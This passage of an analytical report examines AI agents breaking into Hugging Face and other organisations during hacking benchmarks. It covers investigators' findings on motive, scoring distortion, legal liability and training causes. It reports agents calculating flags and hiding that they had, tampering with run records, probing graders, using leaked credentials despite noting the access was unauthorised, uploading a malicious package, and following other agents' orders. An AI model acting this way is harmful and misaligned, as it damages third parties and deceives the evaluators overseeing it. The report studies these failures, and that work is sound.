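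METR's findings, published on 26 August, make this hard to accept as the main explanation, because the agents already had a way to produce the right flags by the time of the break-in. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested that ExploitGym calculated its flags from information about the task and a secret value, rather than generating them at random. According to the agents' messages, that value was a publicly known default. Another agent then extracted the real flag from its target and found that it matched the calculated one. Within hours, the agents on the board had a method for calculating the flag for any task without attacking anything.

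The agents could have stopped there if they had needed only the correct string. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a judge that examines the transcript, and they expected this judge to reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. Some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task, because its appearance in the transcript would expose them.

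The agents already had the answer, so their goal was to make it look earned. METR believes that this goal accounted for most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents tried to replace their target with an easier one, and others probed the grading process. METR also detected agents tampering with the records of their own runs in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale.

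The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn from them how the grader worked. Some also believed that Hugging Face might host part of the grader or even the targets, though METR could not work out why they believed this. The agent that had been assigning tasks sent others to look for such a connection. They found none, and the assigning agent seemed to lose interest in the attack.

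The agents broke into Hugging Face to get past a second grader that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up. If so, any agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag, and a model could have earned a perfect score on ExploitGym without exploiting a single flaw. OpenAI's set-up would also have accepted flags captured through the wrong flaw, which were common in Wang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's report mentions neither the calculated flags nor whether the second grader was running.

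For direct evidence of motive, METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when recruitment peaked. The model recorded every motive that appeared in each agent's reasoning, so most agents count under more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its source code or access to it | 97 |
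| A solution, or records of other attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the same model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Nearly nine in ten of these agents showed some interest in solutions or records, so the July story has some basis.

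The two motives are also hard to separate. A record of someone else's run might contain a working attack and show how the grader had judged it. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was searching for anything useful more than following a plan to steal an answer key. It was looking for hidden logs of earlier attempts at its own task. It noted that another agent had already searched one set of recordings and found nothing, but reasoned that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration".

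OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Its discussion of reward hacking says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of trying to find or steal the solution to a task. But the report also says the models tried to convince the evaluator that they had not cheated to get their flags, which fits METR's account better than OpenAI's.

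Part of the difference may come from timing. OpenAI dates the agents' interest in Hugging Face to 8 July, when some were already asking for test material hosted there. METR's figures on motive come from agents that joined three days later, when the board had the calculated flags and discussion there focused on the grader. Agents could have first looked to Hugging Face for solutions and later attacked it mainly for information about the grader.

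On balance, METR's explanation is better supported. It rests on a breakdown of individual agents' reasoning, while OpenAI gives no comparable figures for motive. It also fits the agents' situation better. Many were already convinced that their task was impossible and had a string they believed to be the correct flag, so an answer key would have added little.

### Limits of the outside inquiry

Three people carried out the investigation, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

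OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out the training runs in which agents first used message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or whether the agents had hacked targets that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

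By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to trace who wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, so the figures for the number of agents and messages are fairly reliable.

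The findings on motive are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make those agents' motives look more innocent than they were. The breakdown of 100 agents came from this AI-assisted reading, and METR did not have time to check it closely, so the 60% and 30% are best read as a rough ranking.

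GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but is not confident that METR would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report before publication. It withheld some details of how the internal model was trained and limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, none of the additional redactions were important to its conclusions. METR also says that it wants companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents and that this influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

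The investigators also had no access to the internal model. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not run the most direct test of motive, which would have been to give the model the same tasks again, tell it that only the flag counted, and see whether it still looked for a way into Hugging Face.

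## How an answer taken by a breach differs from a wrong answer

The break-in at Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, confirms that the company's grader required only the flag, which most of the agents already had.

In July, agents were therefore in a position to pass tasks they had not done, and they had also entered another company's systems. Either problem could have occurred without the other, and a wrong answer involves neither. The National Law Review's *AI Models Were Asked To Solve The Test* (2026) compares the models to exam candidates who leave the hall and steal the answer sheet from the staff room. Those candidates gain marks they did not earn and also commit a break-in, whereas a candidate who writes nonsense only loses marks. The comparison fits OpenAI's July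 account better than METR's findings.

### What happens to the score

A wrong answer lowers a model's score, and the evaluator learns something true about the model as long as the task is possible and the answer key is right. If the model instead breaks into a system and takes the answer, its score rises because the evaluator records a pass where an honest attempt would have failed. An evaluator who sees only the total, such as 55 passes out of 100, cannot tell which passes came from solving the task.

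A short formula gives the size of the error. Let *s* be the share of tasks the model solves, and *q* the chance that it passes an unsolved task by cheating. The unsolved tasks make up 1 − *s* of the total, and a fraction *q* of them pass as well, so the pass rate, the share of tasks marked as passed, is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

Suppose that a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks (*s* = 0.40) and passes a quarter of the other 60 by cheating (*q* = 0.25). It passes 40 + 15 = 55 tasks, a pass rate of 0.55.

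Evaluators usually deal with an unreliable score by running more tasks, but this reduces only the error due to chance. The standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone is likely to move a score, is about 0.05 for this pass rate on 100 tasks and about 0.005 on 10,000. The excess of 0.15 is the same in both cases because it comes from cheating.

Cheating can also distort rankings. Suppose an honest model takes the same test and solves half the tasks. It is the better model, but it scores 0.50 and the cheating model scores 0.55. On 100 tasks, the honest model would still tie or win by luck about one time in four. On 10,000 tasks, the cheating model would come out ahead almost every time, so the extra data would only make people surer of the wrong ranking. The cheating model would lead at any *q* above about 0.17, the point at which it passes 10 of its 60 unsolved tasks by cheating.

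| Invented model | Share solved (*s*) | Chance of cheating through an unsolved task (*q*) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, solves half | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Solves fewer, cheats on some of the rest | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Weak, cheats on half of the rest | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Can get any answer it likes | any value | 1 | 1.00 |

The two models that score 0.55 differ fourfold in skill. An evaluator who knew *q* could calculate *s* from the pass rate, but *q* cannot be determined from the pass rate alone, so the evaluator has to find it by examining what the model did.

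The last row resembles the case of the July agents with their calculated flags. When *q* is 1, the score carries no information about skill.

Cheating could change how models rank, because they seem unlikely to all cheat at the same rate. If they did, the gaps between their scores would shrink but their order would stay the same. AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and thinks the rate depends substantially on how each developer trained its model.

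The formula assumes that a model cheats only on tasks it would otherwise fail, but a model may also cheat on tasks it could have solved. Suppose that the invented model with 55 passes cheated on 10 of the 40 tasks it could solve. An evaluator who discards every cheated pass will count 30 solved tasks instead of 40. The solve rate, the share of tasks passed without cheating, is therefore a lower bound on ability. The pass rate isn't a strict upper bound, because a model can use up its time on a failed break-in and fail a task it could have solved.

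A copied answer inflates the score by the same amount whether the model found it in a walkthrough on a public website or took it from a file on a private server.

### Who bears the cost

A wrong answer wastes some of the evaluator's computing time, while a breach burdens people who never agreed to take part in the test. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Hugging Face had to close the hole, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and notify law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI services, safety filters that could not distinguish defenders from attackers blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used an openly downloadable model on its own servers.

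California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. According to the complaint, as summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and that some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

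Unlike a wrong answer or other kinds of cheating, a breach can leave other people with damage to clean up. The search agents that read copied benchmark questions on public pages inflated their scores slightly but left no such damage.

The harm also doesn't depend on whether the breach gets the model a pass. In the case AISI described, the model attacked the evaluator's infrastructure and failed. If an attempt like that ends with no answer, a grader will record the same failure as for a model that tried honestly and got stuck, so an evaluator who looks only at scores will miss the attempted break-in.

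### Ability and conduct

A wrong answer shows a limit of a model's ability, while a breach shows how the model behaves when it reaches that limit, and it is hard to predict either the limit or the behavior from the other.

The July incident is good evidence for this, because all the agents involved ran on just two models, yet they did not all behave alike. OpenAI quotes one agent that saw others on the message board gaining control of Hugging Face's machines and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another described the activity as infrastructure hacking and also stayed out. There is no reason to think these agents were less able than those that joined in.

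After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Giving the model the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses in production could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and a different harness may also restrict what a model can do. But a drop of that size, with no change to the model, suggests that much of the behaviour depends on how the developer sets the model up. By contrast, a reminder to stay within bounds probably wouldn't correct a wrong answer.

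### What a better model changes

A more capable model gives fewer wrong answers and has fewer unsolved tasks left to cheat on, so the excess in its score would shrink if *q* stayed the same. But *q* may rise with capability, because cheating takes skill.

CAISI's logs from one comparison on the hacking benchmark Cybench show that every model tried to guess at least one flag, and no guess worked. Only o3, in one instance, and GPT-5, in three, passed a task by finding its answer online. CAISI describes both as more recent and more capable than the other models. Four instances are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the idea that many models will try a shortcut and only the stronger ones can make it work.

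Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an improved model solves 60% of the tasks instead of 40%, but passes half of the rest by cheating instead of a quarter. Its excess rises from 0.15 to 0.20, even though it is better at the tasks.

The more capable models in AISI's tests did not attempt to cheat more often. AISI worries instead that a more capable model may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they succeed, so the risk can grow even if the rate of attempts stays flat. The least capable models in CAISI's comparison could do little that was more harmful than guessing.

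### Whether breaking in shows the skill under test

ExploitGym is a hacking test, and the agents hacked into a real company, so it may seem strange to say that they failed to demonstrate hacking ability. The blogger seldo writes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that the break-in should have surprised nobody, because the benchmark's paper had already described GPT-5.5 using flaws other than the assigned ones.

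The intrusion is strong evidence that the models are dangerous attackers. It is arguably stronger evidence than any benchmark score, because nobody had simplified Hugging Face's systems for a test. OpenAI treats the incident as a warning about what its models can do.

An ExploitGym score is meant to show that a model can turn a particular flaw into a working attack. A breach shows some hacking skill, but it isn't evidence of that ability. The agents on the message board were mostly stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. And some unearned passes on hacking tests, such as a calculated flag or GPT-4o's flooded server, take very little hacking.

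A fair comparison between models would also be impossible. No other model had the same opportunities, and because the agents pooled their discoveries, the result cannot be attributed to any single run.

A breach also goes beyond what the model was permitted to do. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, says that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them "to leave the building". GPT-5.5's use of unassigned flaws doesn't show that leaving was allowed, because attacking a neighbouring flaw in the target software is very different from entering another company's network. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that an attack on an outside company was clearly not an acceptable way of doing the test.

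Evaluators should treat the intrusion as a separate finding about both capability and conduct, and exclude it from the ExploitGym score.

### Shortcuts that users want

People who use AI models at work often want them to find shortcuts. A programmer fixing a bug would be glad if the model found that the latest release of the software already contains the fix. When o3 did the same thing on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI counted it as cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden efficiencies and shortcuts can be exactly what one wants from an intelligent agent, which makes the boundary with cheating "difficult to draw during training".

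The two cases differ in the purpose of the task. The programmer wants working software and doesn't care who wrote the fix, while the evaluator doesn't need the fix, which already exists, and wants to know whether the model could have written it. So whether an answer is unearned depends on what the person who set the task wanted from it, which a model may not be able to infer.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the purpose is clear. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular value. The site had no function for setting the time, but the agent discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. The result matched the instruction exactly. Some people would call that resourceful on a throwaway test machine,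 but it would be tampering with records on a company's live website.

The agent shows the same ingenuity in both settings, but what it has permission to access differs. The objection is therefore strong against calling a web search or a look at a project's history misconduct, but very weak when the model breaks into someone else's server, because a user who asks for a shortcut isn't asking the model to use another company's credentials.

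### The insecure environment

Many security experts attribute the July incident to OpenAI's carelessness. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI was being "completely reckless with these models" because it had reduced the guardrails, used inadequate sandboxes and not monitored closely enough to stop a run in time. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test seemed neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. In the same article, Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, called this kind of testing "totally normal" but thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to isolate the test environment completely.

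They spoke in general terms, before OpenAI published its detailed accounts, but those accounts largely support them. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software repository to exchange messages and get into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now says that the incident "should never have occurred".

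Who is to blame is a different question from how to classify what the models did. Data protection law already treats the two separately. As HSF Kramer explains, the UK and EU rules define a personal data breach by the failure of security and its consequences, and the definition includes accidents. It has never required a human attacker. A company that loses personal data this way generally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, even if nobody has established who was at fault. Evaluators can likewise log a breach before deciding who is to blame.

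The insecure environment also doesn't fully explain what happened. A much weaker model in the same sandbox would have submitted wrong answers without breaking out. OpenAI's experiment with the ChatGPT set-up also suggests that similarly capable models would have attacked far less often under different instructions. The attack required both a gap in the defences and a model inclined to use it, so patching the gap would not remove the model's inclination to attack.

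Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow that talk of an AI "going rogue" lets a company blame the model instead of admitting to its own botched experiment. This is a good reason to avoid the word "rogue", but the word "breach" doesn't shift responsibility to the model. OpenAI built the model, chose the test and ran the sandbox, so it is at least as responsible for a breach as for a wrong answer.

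### Whether a model can intend a breach

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in the Scientific American article, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this view, the models had no plan to do wrong and were just carrying on with the task. Fortune (2026) went further in late July. One of its headings stated that the AI did not know it was hacking, and the article suggested that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

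Carreira's remark may well be accurate, but extracts from the agents' chains of thought, which OpenAI published in August, count against the idea that the agents didn't know they lacked permission. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and wrote "This is arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution." Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent carried on as though it now had permission. An agent with no wish to damage anything can still state in its reasoning that it lacks permission.

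Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model arrives at an action, so these extracts do not amount to a confession. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, and that when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

The classification doesn't depend on settling this, because logs and access rules can be used to check whether a model entered a system, whether it had permission and whether it got past a barrier. AISI likewise uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. Hobbhahn similarly accepts even "rogue" if it refers to behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, not to malicious goals.

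Evidence about a model's reasoning still helps predict whether clearer rules would prevent a breach. They may stop an agent that proceeds because it has misread the rules, but they probably won't stop one that writes that it lacks permission and proceeds anyway.

### What lawyers say about unauthorised access

Intent is harder to set aside in criminal law. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers unauthorised access to computers. The law firms Alston & Bird (2026) and Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, agree that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would probably have broken it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports, the result "would read like a criminal indictment".

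But no employee did those things or asked for them. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in its present form. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks a case is more viable. He argues that the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but that after several such incidents no company can.

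Other lawyers focus on recklessness. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a part of the CFAA that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that testing a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to outside systems could qualify. They also cite Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

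The argument's weak point is that the provision requires intentional access before recklessness is considered. Morris deliberately released a program that would enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI set its agents to work on targets inside a sandbox. HSF Kramer finds a similar obstacle in Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Recklessness there concerns the harm from a knowingly unauthorised act, so it does not seem to cover an operator who was unaware of the act. Mishcon de Reya asks whether there is a gap in the law, and whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should sometimes be an offence in itself.

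Civil claims may be easier. An AI agent is not a legal person, so any liability has to fall on the people or organisations around it, and HSF Kramer expects that courts can apply the ordinary rules of negligence. Employers can also be liable for what a rogue employee does at work, even without knowing about it, but nobody has yet established whether this rule extends to AI agents.

Two lawsuits in California are testing parts of this. In September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over alleged violations of the state's anti-hacking law. The group is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the complaint cites a state law that bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI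 calls the case "completely without merit".

The attorney general's suit, filed on 16 November, relies less on what the agents or their operators knew during the attack. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a passage accusing OpenAI of developing models that "cheat on tasks" and carry out cyberattacks on third parties, which it lists as separate failings. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

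## Why models go after the answer instead of the task

In July 2026, the same month as OpenAI's case, the UK's AISI caught agents targeting real people and organisations during a hacking test, and Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Because conditions differed between these tests, comparing them makes it possible to check some of the explanations OpenAI has given for its case.

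In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist through very long runs, and messages from some agents that drew others away from their goal. The report also describes shortcuts that training had rewarded and notes that the agents ran without the instructions and tools that OpenAI uses in its products. No published account describes retraining a model with one of these causes removed to see whether the behaviour goes away, which would be the most direct test.

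### Tasks with no honest solution

A model given an impossible task fails if it gives up or submits a wrong answer, so it can pass only by cheating.

Nobody knows exactly how many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. The tasks come from real flaws, and some real flaws can crash a program but never let an attacker take control of it. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the 898 tasks are impossible, or about 270 to 360. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post whose author emailed the designers, this estimate assumes that the usual security protections are switched off. Yet over many attempts, OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 198 tasks, or 22%.

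These figures are hard to reconcile. A model can't solve an impossible task, so there should be at least as many unsolved tasks as impossible ones. Either fewer tasks are impossible than the designers think, or OpenAI's models got some correct answers by an unintended route. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag and would have accepted one captured through a neighbouring flaw. The blog post also raises the possibility that OpenAI ran the tasks with the protections on, which would make more of them impossible. When Wang and colleagues switched the protections on and reran the tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, its successes fell from 120 to 21.

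Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some OpenAI model had solved.

Part of this gap may exist only because an agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while one that is stuck may have days to look around. The agents' reasoning is better evidence that impossibility itself played a part. METR quotes an agent that acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another planned to exploit some infrastructure as a backup in case its task was impossible.

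METR also explains why stuck agents turned to the software repository. ExploitGym tasks involve flaws in existing software, so stuck agents often consider downloading another version or looking online for instructions, and the repository was the obvious place to try both.

Similar behaviour had appeared two months earlier, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the repository. On 12 May, another agent left the first of the repository notes, asking for a missing file from a protein database. The next day, a third agent, which did have internet access, looked for the same file on Hugging Face using someone's publicly exposed credentials.

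An impossible task doesn't always lead to cheating. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in July and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 of them had a task that had never been solved, yet only about 1,200 agents used the main board. Some of the others may not have found the board. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged that a flaw was unusable and stopped early. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, out of the two hours allowed, and solved seven tasks. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, spent an average of 67 minutes and solved 15.

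### Long runs

Models solve more tasks when they keep trying, so developers train them to persist. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task. Opus 4.6 solved almost no new tasks after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well after the second hour. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks.

In July, OpenAI set different limits on how much its agents could reason, some far higher than its products allow. It found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the link with task difficulty, because OpenAI set the limits itself, but it doesn't show why the extra reasoning mattered.

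One possibility is that a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to break the rules without making it more inclined to do so. Suppose an agent has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a forbidden route on each turn. Over 375 turns, the average for GPT-5.5 in the published experiments, the chance that it tries at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁷⁵, or about 31%. Over 3,750 turns, it is about 98%.

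The other possibility is that a model becomes more inclined to break the rules as it runs out of legitimate ideas. OpenAI says that its models often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time, which favours this explanation, but it gives no per-turn rate that would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, an evaluator who tests a model only in short runs will underestimate how often it breaks the rules in long ones.

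### How one rewarded shortcut becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score doesn't reflect how the model earned it, so if an attempt passes because the model found and copied a hidden file, training makes both the searching and the copying more likely.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can build up. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the model takes a shortcut, *c* the chance that a shortcut passes, and *h* the chance that an honest attempt passes. If each round of training makes a strategy more common in proportion to how often it passes, the new share is

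*p*′ = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of attempts, and shortcuts pass 90% of the time while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. After one round of training, the share of shortcuts is 8%, after two it is 45%, and after three it is 88%. Real training changes the share in much smaller steps, but in the same direction.

On an impossible task, *h* is zero, so every rewarded attempt is a shortcut. In this simple mathematical model, a single round is then enough to make every attempt a shortcut. But training can only reward a shortcut that the AI has tried, and long runs make it more likely to find one. The AI also uses the same network for all its tasks, so what it learns on one can carry over to others.

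OpenAI found real examples when it searched its past training runs. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to where the original was stored, used this to access the program and copied it exactly. The grader rewarded the copy. The agent that took over a machine to change the time on a social media post was also rewarded.

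OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but some still get through. At the scale of its training, it has difficulty ensuring that every task can be completed the intended way. Agents were especially likely to probe their environment when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past runs to see whether such behaviour had become more common. Cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in version history. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure also became more frequent in one of the runs that produced the internal model.

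These reviews show that the grader rewarded some shortcuts and that probing became more common. OpenAI infers that the rewards contributed to the increase in probing, and that the habit carried over to ExploitGym. This is the most natural reading, and it is what we would expect from reinforcement learning. But a model that becomes more capable during training may also find more openings without being any more inclined to look for them. Training the model again without the faulty rewards would distinguish the two explanations.

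METR suggests that training may also explain why the agents went to great lengths to falsify records of their actions but did not try to alter their written reasoning, even though that reasoning would have exposed them. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning, so the agents may have learned to act as if graders won't read it. They could also have picked this up from the ExploitGym paper.

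Results from a later model provide indirect evidence that training matters. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings, and advises reading such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested.

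### The influence of other agents

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through a collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one of the runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. The internal model was also being trained while agents were using the first message board, so it may have learned to leave notes in the repository before it was tested on ExploitGym in July.

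The agents sometimes helped one another in ways that are hard to explain if each was only after its own score. METR describes agents that agreed to take down their own target to see whether an easier one would replace it. If the experiment failed, they would almost certainly fail their task. One agent promised to do this, reasoning "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay because it was reluctant to lose its remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise out of fairness and because the result would be valuable to many others. Other agents prepared scripts to send back information about the grader after their own runs had ended, when the information could no longer help them.

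Several of these volunteers had less to lose because they had already seen the calculated flag for their task and believed that the grader would disqualify them for it. Other agents used this to pressure them, arguing that a doomed run could still help hundreds of others. But METR also found agents freely sharing tools and discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task, and it did not notice any trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

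Messages from other agents could also hold an agent back. One agent found working email credentials on a machine that the agents had hacked at Modal, and considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent. Another agent, which was also using the hacked machine, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. They seem to have treated the board as an authority on what was allowed, although the people who set the test had not given it that role.

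Someone at OpenAI suggested to METR that training in collaboration could explain why agents took instructions from one another. METR could not pursue this because the agreed scope of its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Instructions and tools

OpenAI normally runs research models with short, generic instructions. Its coding product, Codex, has its own harness and longer instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In OpenAI's test after the incident, switching to the Codex instructions and harness could cut the rate at which models compromised infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline.

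This is the largest effect reported for any of the proposed causes, and it comes from a direct comparison. But OpenAI ran the test itself and describes the result as preliminary. It changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. "Less than 1% of the baseline" is also a relative figure. If the baseline were one run in ten, the new rate would be below one in a thousand, which could still mean dozens of compromises across tens of thousands of runs.

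The July agents did have one strict rule, which was to use only the specified flaw. *Brief notes* quotes the wording from Wang and colleagues' own experiments. That wording requires the final attack to make meaningful use of the given flaw, and forbids triggering the flaw and then breaking in by other means. The blog post concludes that the agents could hardly have thought they were following instructions, unless OpenAI had changed the prompt substantially.

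That conclusion seems right, but the quoted passage covers only what counts as a valid solution, not what the agent may do to other people's systems while looking for one. The July agents took the rule about valid solutions very seriously and put much of their effort into appearing to have met it. An explicit instruction to stay within bounds does address what the agent may do to other systems, which may be why the Codex instructions seem to have made such a difference.

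### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's models broke into real systems while doing hacking exercises, and as far as the company has reported, they were trying to complete the exercises, not steal an answer key. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet through or from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to TechSpot, the three incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

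Anthropic explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Given those instructions, a real company's server could look like part of the exercise.

Anthropic does not accept this as a full excuse. In its September assessment, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, whereas the agents in OpenAI's test worked hard to hide how they had obtained their flags.

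The incidents therefore suggest that a model may cross a boundary because it has wrongly concluded that the boundary isn't real, a cause OpenAI's account hardly mentions. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the first three incidents were isolated and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Anthropic also saw a model recognise that a target was real and stop without prompting, but this didn't happen in every case.

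### AISI's incident of 28 July

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, an established one and a new one, as settings for hacking exercises. It did 122 runs across seven models. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI later found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

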